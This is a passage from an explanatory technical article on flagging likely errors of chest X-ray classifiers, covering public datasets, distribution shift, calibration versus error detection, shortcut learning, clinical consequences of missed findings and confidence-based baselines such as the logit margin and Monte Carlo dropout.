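# Detecting unreliable predictions of a chest X-ray classifier from its internal activations

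## What the classifier computes and what counts as an unreliable prediction

A chest X-ray classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a chest radiograph and returns a score for each finding on a fixed list, such as pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) or pleural effusion (fluid in the same space). A score above a threshold gives a positive call, meaning that the finding is present, and any other score gives a negative call.

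Research on these classifiers grew rapidly in 2017, when the first very large public collection of radiographs appeared. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a 121-layer network to detect pneumonia and compared it with four radiologists on 420 radiographs. The network had an F1 score of 0.435, and the radiologists averaged 0.387. The F1 score combines the share of positive calls that are right with the share of true cases found. The group then gave the same network fourteen outputs, one per finding, and that design is still common.

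A chest X-ray classifier makes mistakes, and many of its wrong scores look just like its right ones. Between the image and the score, its layers compute many numbers, called internal activations, that the user never sees. Several research groups have looked in these activations for signs of a mistake that don't show in the score.

### The datasets and the shifts between them

Most of the evidence comes from four public collections.

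- NIH ChestX-ray14, which grew out of the database in *ChestX-ray8* (2017), holds 112,120 frontal radiographs of 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 findings that software extracted from the radiology reports.
- CheXpert, which Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, released from Stanford Hospital, holds 224,316 radiographs of 65,240 patients, again with 14 labels taken from reports, plus small validation and test sets that radiologists labelled from the images.
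- MIMIC-CXR, the subject of Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and, by the count in *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025), holds 377,110 images of 65,379 patients.
- VinDr-CXR, which *VinDr-CXR* (2020) describes, holds 18,000 radiographs from two hospitals in Hanoi, and 17 radiologists labelled all of them by hand.

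Labels extracted from reports contain errors, so some apparent mistakes of a classifier are really mistakes of the labels.

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a classifier was trained on and those it is used on. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) distinguishes corrupted images, variants of a disease that were absent from training, and new sites with other scanners and protocols. A change of hospital can bring all of these, along with different patients. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026), the test radiographs differed between sources in both view and patient age. Postero-anterior views, in which the beam enters through the patient's back, made up 62% of the radiographs from the NIH, 16% of the CheXpert radiographs with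 a recorded view, and 100% of those from VinDr-CXR. The median patient was 48 years old at the NIH and 62 at Stanford, the source of CheXpert.

### From radiograph to decision

The 121-layer network in CheXNet is a DenseNet-121, a design that Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016, *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*) developed for photographs. Irvin and colleagues compared it with three other architectures on CheXpert and got their best results with it. Both Chapagai and colleagues (2026) and Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026, *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*) still used it.

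The network is convolutional. Each layer slides a set of small filters across its input, and each filter produces a map, a grid of activations that are high wherever the input matches the filter's pattern. DenseNet-121 groups its layers into four dense blocks. Within a block, every layer receives the maps of all the layers before it and adds 32 maps of its own, whereas a layer in an ordinary network receives only the output of the previous layer. A transition layer between blocks halves the number of maps as well as their width and height. For a radiograph of 320 × 320 pixels, the sizes are as follows:

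| Stage | Map size | Number of maps |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 160 × 160 | 64 |
| Max pooling | 80 × 80 | 64 |
| Dense block 1 (6 layers) | 80 × 80 | 256 |
| Transition | 40 × 40 | 128 |
| Dense block 2 (12 layers) | 40 × 40 | 512 |
| Transition | 20 × 20 | 256 |
| Dense block 3 (24 layers) | 20 × 20 | 1,024 |
| Transition | 10 × 10 | 512 |
| Dense block 4 (16 layers) | 10 × 10 | 1,024 |

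The last block thus leaves a 10 × 10 × 1,024 array. The network then averages each of the 1,024 maps over its 100 positions:

h_k = (1/100) · Σ A_k(u, v), summed over all positions (u, v),

where A_k is the k-th map. The result is the feature vector h, a list of 1,024 numbers that many papers call an embedding. It records how strongly each pattern occurs in the image as a whole, and no longer where.

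For each finding the final layer holds 1,024 weights w and a constant b. It computes

z = w·h + b,

which is the logit, the raw score for that finding. The sigmoid function p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the logit to a probability between 0 and 1. Every finding has its own sigmoid, so the fourteen probabilities need not add up to 1, and a patient can have an effusion and an enlarged heart at once.

The threshold is seldom one half. Chapagai and colleagues picked for each finding the threshold t that gave the best F1 score on validation images from the training hospital. They then measured how far a decision lies from that threshold on the logit scale. This distance is the margin:

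m = ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(t/(1 − t)).

Suppose the logit for effusion is −1.0, which makes the probability 0.27. With a threshold of 0.20, the margin is −1.0 + 1.39 = 0.39, so the classifier calls effusion positive even though the probability is well below 0.5. The absolute value of the margin is the simplest reliability score because it needs only the classifier's output.

The equation for the logit also gives a reason to examine the internal activations as well as the output. The fourteen logits are weighted sums of the same 1,024 numbers, so h can change in at least 1,010 independent directions without changing any logit. Two radiographs can therefore get identical scores from very different feature vectors, one of which may be close to those of thousands of training images while the other is close to none. The algebra shows only that these directions could carry information about mistakes.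 Whether they do is an empirical question, since training shaped the features to produce the fourteen outputs, not to preserve everything else in the image.

A vision transformer computes its logits differently. The version that Chapagai and colleagues trained, ViT-B/16, divides the 320 × 320 image into 400 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and represents each patch as a token, a list of 768 numbers. It adds a class token, which doesn't represent a patch. The tokens exchange information in each layer, and a final linear layer computes the fourteen logits from the class token alone. The class token therefore serves as the feature vector, and the network has no final step that averages over positions.

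### What the layers encode, and who can read them

Early layers of an image network tend to respond to simple local patterns, and late layers to whole objects. The clearest evidence comes from photographs. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) matched individual units with concepts and found that colours and textures dominated the first two convolutional layers, while the fourth and fifth had more detectors for parts, objects and scenes. *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (2018) assumes the same order in mammography and analyses only the final convolutional layer, on the grounds that earlier layers contain mostly low-level gradient features.

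Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models*, ran the same kind of analysis on DenseNet-121 for chest radiographs. They kept the strongest 0.5% of each map's activations and compared the highlighted area with boxes and outlines that mark findings, lung parts and devices. They counted a map as a detector for a concept if the overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) exceeded 0.04. A network trained on CheXpert had 65 such detectors. Giving rare findings more weight in training raised the total to 100 and tripled the number of detectors for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus). An overlap of 4% is a low threshold, and Khakzar and colleagues trust comparisons between networks more than the counts. Still, some internal units do respond to recognisable findings. The extra detectors did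 not improve classification accuracy, which is a reason not to read too much into them.

The best layer for detecting an irregular image depends on the irregularity. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, pasted grey squares onto CheXpert radiographs and tried to detect the altered images from the activations of an 18-layer network. Detection worked better from earlier layers and poorly from the last hidden layer, which most such methods use. The best layer for detecting pacemakers, in a network trained on images without them, differed from the best layer for detecting female patients in a network trained only on men. Halimi and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for why late layers can do poorly. Training makes a network less sensitive to nuisance variation such as blur or sensor noise, so the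 late embedding may no longer contain the irregularities that caused the error.

DenseNet-121 doesn't clearly separate middle from late features, because block four computes only 512 of the 1,024 maps that produce the feature vector. The other 512 come from block three through the last transition layer.

Reading a network's activations requires running its code with its weights. The developer can do this, but a hospital that has bought a commercial product usually can't, because it receives little beyond the output. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) presents a monitor for software that detects bleeding in the skull, designed to work without access to internal components because the products are black boxes. A check that uses activations therefore has to come from the developer, or at least be built with the developer's help. Developers could ship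 a reliability score, but *RAISE* (2023), a proposal for managing the safety of radiology AI, describes such safeguards as "only seldom in place".

### Failures, flags and silent failures

A failure is a decision that disagrees with the reference standard, the labels treated as true for the test. A wrong positive call is a false positive, and a wrong negative call is a missed finding. Each decision covers one finding on one radiograph, so the same radiograph can have a correct decision about the heart and a wrong one about the pleura. Counting this way, Chapagai and colleagues got 303,768 decisions per network from 25,554 radiographs.

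A flag marks a particular decision as likely to be wrong and in need of checking. (Chapagai and colleagues use the word differently, for any positive call.) *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) defines the task formally. The classifier's weights stay frozen, and a separate detector receives the same image and produces a number between 0 and 1. This number should be close to 1 when the classifier's answer differs from the true label and close to 0 when it agrees. The detector computes it from activations at several depths. In ResNet-50, another common convolutional network, these come from five points after the network's main stages and before the final pooling. The developer then picks a cut-off and flags every decision that scores above it, without changing the decision itself.

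Bungert and colleagues call a failure silent when the classifier's decision is wrong but the score used to check it is high. Whether a failure is silent therefore depends on the check as much as on the classifier. In one of their examples, an image from a new clinical centre, the classifier's own output probability was low enough to expose the mistake, but a confidence score that the network had learned in training was high and would not have flagged it. The opposite error is a false alarm, which flags a correct decision and takes up a radiologist's time.

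### Wrong, unusual or badly calibrated

The term "uncertainty" is often used for any of three things. Error detection is about whether a single decision is wrong. Out-of-distribution detection is about whether an image differs from the training images. Calibration is about whether the probabilities are right on average across a set of predictions. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the cases it gives a probability of 0.8 have the finding.

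The pacemaker experiment shows how an image can be unusual without the prediction being wrong. Anthony and Kamnitsas trained networks to recognise pleural effusion on radiographs without support devices, then counted every radiograph with a pacemaker as unusual. A perfect detector of unusual images would mark all of them. But a pacemaker usually sits high on the chest and effusions usually collect at the bottom, so many of the decisions about effusion may have been right. Predictions can also be wrong on ordinary images. Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, point out that detectors of unusual images struggle with subtle errors on ordinary ones. At a hospital that resembles the training hospital, most errors will be of this kind.

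Edema (fluid in the lung tissue) is a case where all three answers differ. Chapagai and colleagues trained their DenseNet-121 on NIH images, where it found 42.4% of the radiographs with edema. On the 720 Stanford radiographs, it found one of 121 (0.8%). It still ranked the Stanford images well, giving a radiograph with edema a higher score than one without in 83% of pairs. All 720 come from a hospital that was absent from training, so a detector of unusual images could reasonably mark them all. As a group, the scores of patients with edema had fallen below the old threshold, and a new threshold set on local images would recover many of the missed cases. An error detector has the harder task of separating the 120 missed cases from the correct negative calls, and neither the new hospital nor the generally low scores are enough to distinguish them.

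A classifier can also do better at an unfamiliar hospital. On the ten findings that Chapagai and colleagues could test in Hanoi, the same network's average ranking score rose from 0.829 to 0.893. They attribute the increase to cleaner labels there.

Calibration is perhaps the easiest of the three to mistake for error detection, since a confident wrong answer looks like a calibration problem. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, built a small simulation to separate the two. To compute the expected calibration error, the usual measure of miscalibration, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of correct predictions, weighting each bin by its size. The measure of error detection is an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision gets a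 higher reliability score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

They drew 10,000 numbers x uniformly between 0 and 1 and let each prediction be correct with probability x. Two imaginary models make the same predictions and differ only in their confidence. Model 1's confidence is x, the true probability of being correct. Model 2's confidence is 0.9 + 0.1x, so it never drops below 90%, even for predictions that are almost sure to be wrong. The calibration error was 0.02 for Model 1 and 0.45 for Model 2, whose average confidence is 95% although only about half of its predictions are correct. Both models detected their errors with an AUROC of 0.82.

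The two figures match because the AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, which adding a constant and shrinking the scale don't change. An overconfident model just needs a higher cut-off for flagging predictions. Even with flawless probabilities, Model 1 has an AUROC well below 1 (exactly 5/6 for this set-up), because some predictions with a 70% chance of being correct will be wrong, and these have the same probability as others that are correct.

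A model's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for detecting errors. For example, a model that is correct nine times in ten and assigns 0.9 to every decision has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5. Temperature scaling, the standard repair for overconfidence, divides all logits by the same constant. This keeps decisions in the same order of confidence, so it cannot improve error detection, as Bernhardt and colleagues note. They also saw no sign in their benchmark of real methods that better calibration reliably brings better error detection. With fourteen findings, a developer could instead divide each finding's logits by a different constant. That keeps the order within each finding but can change the order across findings, which changes the AUROC of a check that pools them.

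## Which errors matter in the clinic and what a silent one costs

The AUROC for error detection weights all errors equally, even though some harm patients far more than others. A missed old rib fracture usually changes nothing for the patient, but a missed pneumothorax can be fatal. The harm also depends on who reads the radiograph after the classifier and how soon.

### Three uses of one classifier

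A hospital can show the classifier's output to the doctor reading the X-ray, use it to set the order of the reading list (triage), or let the software report normal X-rays on its own. One product may do more than one of these jobs. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes Annalise CXR, commercial software that covers up to 124 findings. As a reading aid, it draws outlines and labels on the image. For triage, it runs in the background and only assigns a priority, without an overlay, and each hospital decides beforehand which findings should raise that priority.

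| Use | After a missed pneumothorax | After a false positive | Who can still catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid beside the reader | The reader sees no mark and may stop searching | The reader dismisses the mark or orders a CT scan | The reader, at once |
| Triage | The film waits with the normal ones, and the patient may leave | The film jumps the queue and others wait longer | The radiologist, hours or a day later |
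| Autonomous reading of normal films | The patient gets a normal report | The film goes to a radiologist | After a miss, only a doctor who doubts the report, or an audit |

A small pneumothorax is easy to miss and dangerous if left untreated. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, point out that the diagnosis can depend on a line one millimetre wide. A patient whose pneumothorax is missed may be sent home or put on a ventilator and develop a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air builds up pressure until the circulation fails. They asked 231 emergency physicians in Türkiye to read 20 radiographs, ten of them with a pneumothorax. Before seeing any software output, the physicians recognised only 54.8% of the subtle ones. A human reader can catch a pneumothorax that the classifier misses, but the cases that software misses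 are probably often hard for people too.

Triage can delay the radiologist's report on a film that the software wrongly sorts as normal. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* describes a Singapore clinic that introduced triage in January 2025. Radiologists report films sorted as abnormal the same day and films sorted as normal by the next day. A primary care doctor may act on a film sorted as normal before the report arrives, or ask for an early read if unsure. If the software misses a pneumothorax, the patient may therefore spend the night at home with it before a radiologist sees the film.

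When software reads films autonomously, the risk from a missed finding depends on its other calls on the same film. If it misses a pneumothorax but makes a positive call for effusion, the film still goes to a radiologist, who may then see both. The dangerous film is one on which every call is negative and at least one is wrong. A false positive on a film with a missed finding can even protect the patient, because it sends the film to a radiologist.

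Elsewhere, false positives waste time and money and expose patients to unnecessary radiation. The software in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* flagged 112 of 458 normal films as abnormal, sometimes because it mistook a nipple shadow for a lung opacity. It is less clear how many extra scans such errors cause. In the Turkish simulation, physicians intended to order a CT in 8.1% of readings before they saw the output and 26.7% afterward. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because physicians who were initially sure of a pneumothorax were counted as not wanting a scan. AuntMinnieEurope's *SERAM 2026* (2026) reports that specialist referrals fell and CT use did not rise after emergency staff at a Spanish hospital began using AI triage. This before-and-after comparison covered one hospital and had no parallel control group, so other changes could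 explain the result.

A later check can catch some errors. *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs*, from the European Society of Radiology, describes software that compares each film with the radiologist's signed report. It identified confirmed, clinically relevant missed findings, including pneumothoraces, in 0.1% of 25,104 radiographs. But the check cannot catch a finding that both the radiologist and the software miss.

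### Whether wrong output misleads the reader

The table is based on the assumption that a doctor who reads the film can overrule the classifier. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount the evidence against it, makes that assumption less certain.

The clearest measurements come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each image came with a grade that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten of these grades were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

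| Experience of the reader | Correct grades, right suggestion | Correct grades, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better, but even the best group got fewer than half of the grades right when the suggestion was wrong. This isn't an estimate of the error rate in daily practice, because the product was imaginary and a suggestion can sway a choice among several grades more than a decision about whether a finding is present.

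*Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* reports that Bernstein and colleagues found radiologists made more false positives on chest radiographs when the AI result was wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes chest radiograph research in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after the researchers had told them that the system was unreliable. A flag is also a warning, so clinicians may ignore it too. Unlike a general caution, a flag singles out a particular decision, but whether that is enough to change what readers do needs to be tested separately.

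Readers also reject correct output. Cırıl and colleagues used only films that the software read correctly, so their study can't measure the harm from software errors. In 339 readings, a physician first ruled out a pneumothorax that was present. After seeing the software mark it, the physicians ordered a CT in 211 of these readings and kept their original conclusion in the other 128.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) analysed 324 chest radiographs that up to ten radiologists had read with and without AI. The radiologists were right in 91.9% of decisions without the AI and 92.3% with it, while the AI alone was right in 92.0%. These similar averages hid the fact that AI guidance helped in some cases and not in others. Sun and colleagues then trained a small program to choose, for each image and finding, between the AI's answer, a radiologist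 alone and a radiologist with AI guidance. This raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38.2% of cases going to a radiologist.

A version of the program given only the name of the finding, with no information about the image, reached the same 97.5%. For any given finding, it had to make the same choice on every radiograph, so its gain came entirely from differences between findings. Adding a feature vector from a separate image network lowered its accuracy to 94.4%. The dataset is small, and Sun and colleagues had to pool the radiologists into one composite reader, so this is weak evidence against image features in general. It still suggests that a check can appear to use information from the image when it has only learned which findings the classifier is bad at.

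### Normal films without a radiologist

Autonomous reading removes the human reader for at least some films. British law doesn't currently allow this, because a human operator has to sign each report, but the software company Oxipit holds a European certificate for a product that does it.

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial, in which software runs on real patients' films without influencing their care. A version of Annalise CXR ran for a year at five NHS hospital sites and labelled 12,422 of 63,083 adult radiographs normal (20%) and the other 50,661 abnormal. Its sensitivity, the share of abnormal films it labelled abnormal, was 97%. Its specificity, the share of normal films it labelled normal, was 35%. Experts reviewed the films for which the software's label differed from the report. They set aside 412 cases in which the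 error came from the program that reads the reports, and found 31 clinically significant misses, mostly subtle or overlapping lesions.

Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05%, which is 31 out of all 63,083 radiographs. Autonomous reporting would affect only the patients whose radiographs the software called normal, and for them the rate is 31 in 12,422, or about one in 400. Even that may be too low, because the search for misses started from disagreements with the radiologists' reports and so left out any tumour that both the software and the radiologist overlooked.

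An earlier conference study found a similar figure. It compared Oxipit's ChestLink with 82,761 British clinical reports, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. The software cleared 9,821 films that clinicians had also reported as normal, and another 426 that clinicians had reported as abnormal. Of those 426 disagreements, 15 were clinically significant.

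A Danish study shows how much radiologists' reports leave out. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues had three thoracic radiologists label the films of 1,529 patients, then compared AI software and the original reports with these labels. The software identified 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal films and 616 of 617 critical ones, while the reports identified 779 of 1,078 and 558 of 597. The one critical film that the software missed showed a subtle pneumonia, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. To reach this sensitivity, the software had to be set very cautiously, and it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal films, or 7.8% of the workload.

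The group's second study, summarised in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), compared the severity of the software's mistakes with that of human ones. The researchers lowered the software's sensitivity to 87.2%, the level of the radiology reports, so that software and reports each missed 158 abnormal films. A chest radiologist then graded every miss without knowing its source. A miss was critical if the radiologist would have phoned the referring doctor immediately, checked the patient's file for action already taken, or asked in the report for follow-up imaging. Although the number of misses was equal, the software's were more severe on average. Louis Plesner, the lead author, suggests that this is because radiologists know why the patient came in, while the software lacks that information. At more cautious settings,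 the software made fewer critical misses than the reports.

Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed eleven studies and concluded that such systems are ready for clinical practice. Only two of the studies were prospective, and the reviewers rated five as having a high risk of bias. The best figures, 290 misses among 260,348 abnormal films and no false positives, come from a study that also has Vasilev as its first author. In other results, the balance between misses and false positives varies widely. At visa screening centres in the United Arab Emirates, software missed 749 of 19,632 abnormal films and made 354,308 false positives. In an Indian study, software missed 1,011 of 3,033 abnormal films and made four false positives.

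*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that errors also become harder to find when no human reads the film, because hospitals now find them partly by comparing one reader's report with another's. The paper suggests giving radiologists a random sample of the films that the software calls normal. At one significant miss in 400, a sample of 1,000 films would contain two or three, enough to reveal a severe failure but not a gradual decline in performance.

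### Why a wrong answer can be confident

The classifier misses some cases because the signs of disease are faint. It misses others because it has learned a shortcut, relying on something that accompanies the disease, such as the hospital, the scanner or a chest drain, instead of the disease itself. A shortcut can produce a very confident score because these features are often far easier to recognise than the disease.

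The classic demonstration is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 radiographs from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films, 1.2% of the NIH films and 1.0% of the Indiana films. A DenseNet-121 trained on Mount Sinai and NIH films together separated films with and without pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.931 on new films from the same two sources. The same model had an AUROC of 0.815 on the Indiana films, 0.805 on Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on NIH films alone.

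The network did better on the pooled films than on either half because pooling adds comparisons between films from different hospitals, which are easy for a network that can tell the hospitals apart. To check how easy, Zech and colleagues ranked the films by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone and got an AUC of 0.861.

The figure follows almost entirely from the case numbers. By the overall rates, about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai, but only 20% of the films without pneumonia did. For a score with just two values,

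AUC = (1 + 0.92 − 0.20)/2 = 0.86.

Networks can identify which hospital a film came from. One that Zech and colleagues trained for the purpose correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films. The metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image helped, but blanking them out would not remove the shortcut, because on average 36 of 49 regions of an NIH film were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

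To test whether the pneumonia network used the hospital a film came from as a shortcut, researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, always with 5% pneumonia overall. A stronger link between hospital and pneumonia raised the AUC on new films from those two hospitals and lowered it on films from Indiana. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.739 at the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the contrast is large.

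On the logit scale, a pneumonia rate of 34.2% is −0.65 and a rate of 1.2% is −4.41, so a network that has learned these rates starts 3.76 lower for a film that looks like an NIH film than for one that looks like Mount Sinai's. Signs of pneumonia in the lungs have to make up the difference. If they are too faint, the patient's score falls far below the decision threshold, and a check based on that margin accepts the missed pneumonia as a reliable negative.

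Shortcuts can also exist within a single hospital's data. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable radiographs taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

The chest drain is the most worrying example. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a drain, so many NIH films labelled with pneumothorax also show one. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the drain. In an emergency department, it could then miss patients who have a pneumothorax but no drain yet, who most need the diagnosis.

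Checks on the internal activations may also miss such an error. The activations do contain information about the hospital, which in the pneumonia study accounted for more of the main variation in the feature vectors than pneumonia did. But neither a drain nor its absence is unusual in the training data, so a detector of unusual images is unlikely to flag an untreated pneumothorax. A detector trained on past errors could learn the pattern only if its training set includes untreated cases with correct labels.

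### Patients whose findings go unnoticed

Shortcuts and uneven training data can also make a classifier miss more findings in some groups of patients than in others. Nash and colleagues note that some studies have found lower sensitivity in minority ethnic groups, and warn that what counts as a normal radiograph may vary between groups. With autonomous reading, this underdiagnosis would mean that sick patients in the affected groups receive normal reports more often than other patients with the same disease.

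Overall sensitivity can hide a group of patients whose findings are missed more often. Suppose that one tenth of the patients with a finding belong to a group in which sensitivity is 90%, and that it is 98% for everyone else. The overall sensitivity is 97.2%, even though patients in the smaller group are five times as likely to be missed. A reliability score based on the margin could make the problem worse. If the classifier gives the group systematically lower scores, as happened with edema on the Stanford films, its missed findings lie further below the threshold and so appear more reliable. Developers therefore need to count silent failures separately for each group, which requires enough confirmed cases in each.

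### Separate flags for missed findings and false positives

Training one flag on all failures together would be a mistake, because the flag could do well on average by recognising nipple shadows and old fractures while finding hardly any missed disease. In the NHS trial, the published percentages imply that roughly 21,800 films the software called abnormal had normal reports, while only about 750 it called normal had abnormal reports. False positives made up about 97% of all disagreements.

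The mix of errors also differs by finding. In *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs*, a study of emergency films, the software detected every pneumothorax, but only 11% of the results it marked as doubtful for pneumothorax were truly positive. The perfect sensitivity is not very informative because the prevalence of pneumothorax was only 0.38%, which left few cases to miss. The software detected only 59.7% of pleural effusions, which were present in 9.1% of patients. A flag for this product would mostly have to catch errors among positive or doubtful results for pneumothorax and negative results for effusion.

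Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If a second look has a burden r and prevents a harm of size C whenever the decision is wrong, it is worthwhile when the probability of an error exceeds r/C. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a missed pneumothorax is 500 times as bad as the burden of a second look, and an unnecessary CT scan is ten times as bad. The hospital should then flag a negative call when its error probability exceeds 0.2%, and a positive call only when it exceeds 10%.

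So the practical choice is to build two flags, one to detect missed disease among negative calls and one to detect false positives among positive calls. Clinically significant misses are counted separately. In autonomous reading, safety depends on the first flag, since a radiologist reads every film with a positive call anyway. A hospital that uses the classifier as a reading aid needs both flags, because a wrong mark or a missing one can mislead the reader.

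## Measuring a flag against the classifier's own confidence

Building a flag from internal activations takes time and data. The classifier's output already provides a reliability score, so the flag is worth building only if it catches errors that this score misses. Testing this requires a properly made confidence baseline and a measure of how well a score separates wrong decisions from right ones. Both have pitfalls, and researchers still disagree about the measure.

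### Scores from a single run

The standard baseline uses the classifier's highest probability as its confidence score. In a network that picks one of several classes, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. For a single finding on a radiograph, the score is the larger of p, the probability that the finding is present, and 1 − p, the probability that it is absent.

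Entropy measures how evenly the probability spreads over the options. For one finding it is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.69 when p is 0.5. High entropy means low confidence. With two options, entropy and the highest probability both depend only on how far p is from 0.5, so they rank decisions identically. With more options they can differ, though perhaps not by much: Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, got error-detection AUROCs of 0.9233 and 0.9230 from them on small photographs in ten classes.

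Both scores go wrong when the threshold isn't 0.5. Bernhardt and colleagues note that the highest probability is the probability of the chosen answer only at that threshold. They left the entropy-based score out of their two yes-or-no tasks for the same reason. Five decisions with a threshold of 0.20 show the problem:

| Probability p | Call | Highest probability | Size of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
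| 0.05 | Negative | 0.95 | 1.56 |
| 0.19 | Negative | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| 0.21 | Positive | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | Positive | 0.50 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | Positive | 0.90 | 3.58 |

Judged by highest probability, the two borderline calls look fairly safe, and the call at 0.50 looks the least safe of the five even though it is far above the threshold. The margin puts the positive calls in a sensible order.

A simpler repair would be to use the probability of the call itself, p for a positive call and 1 − p for a negative one. Within one finding and one kind of call, this ranks predictions in the same order as the margin. Across findings it can fail, because training often distorts the probabilities. Chapagai and colleagues gave positive examples extra weight to make up for their rarity. The weight was 8 for twelve of the fourteen findings, 7.4 for effusion and 4.7 for infiltration. In an ideal network,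 a weight of 8 adds ln 8 = 2.08 to every logit, so an output of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of one in nine. The logit of a threshold tuned on the same outputs rises by the same amount, so subtracting it to get the margin cancels the shift.

Two calls with the same margin can differ greatly in how likely they are to be wrong. If the probabilities in the table were accurate, the positive call at 0.21 would be wrong 79% of the time and the negative call at 0.19 only 19% of the time. This is a statistical reason, in addition to the clinical one, for evaluating positive and negative calls separately.

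Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found a less obvious fault in the baseline. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so softmax outputs very close to 1 round to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked against each other. For a vision transformer tested on small photographs, the highest probability had an error-detection AUROC of 0.859 with ordinary 32-bit numbers and 0.949 with 64-bit numbers. A new method with an AUROC between these figures would beat the baseline only at 32-bit precision. A margin computed directly from the logit avoids the problem.

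### Scores from repeated runs

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's activations at each step, so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on after training. The same radiograph then produces a slightly different probability on each run, and the average over T runs replaces the single output:

p̄ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T)/T.

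One can compute the margin or the entropy from this average, or measure how much the runs disagree. Two runs that both give 0.5 have the same average as two runs that give 0.1 and 0.9, so the entropy of the average is 0.69 for both pairs. The average of the two runs' entropies is 0.69 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second. Mutual information measures disagreement as the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies, which is 0 for the first pair and 0.37 for the second.

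Bernhardt and colleagues used ten runs and saw no notable gain from more, while Jaeger and colleagues used 50. The method needs a network with dropout layers that can be left on during prediction, so a hospital can't use it with a product that doesn't let it change the network. It takes little extra computation if the only dropout comes just before the final layer, because the feature vector then stays the same across runs and the computer repeats only the last weighted sum.

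An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks of the same design, each trained from different random starting weights, and uses the average in place of a single network's output. Bernhardt and colleagues trained five networks per task and combined them three at a time. Training and running an ensemble both take more computation as the number of networks grows. Averaging changes some decisions, usually for the better. On chest radiographs with and without signs of pneumonia, the classification AUC rose from 0.871 for one network to 0.877 for three.

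The last score compares a radiograph x with its mirror image x̃:

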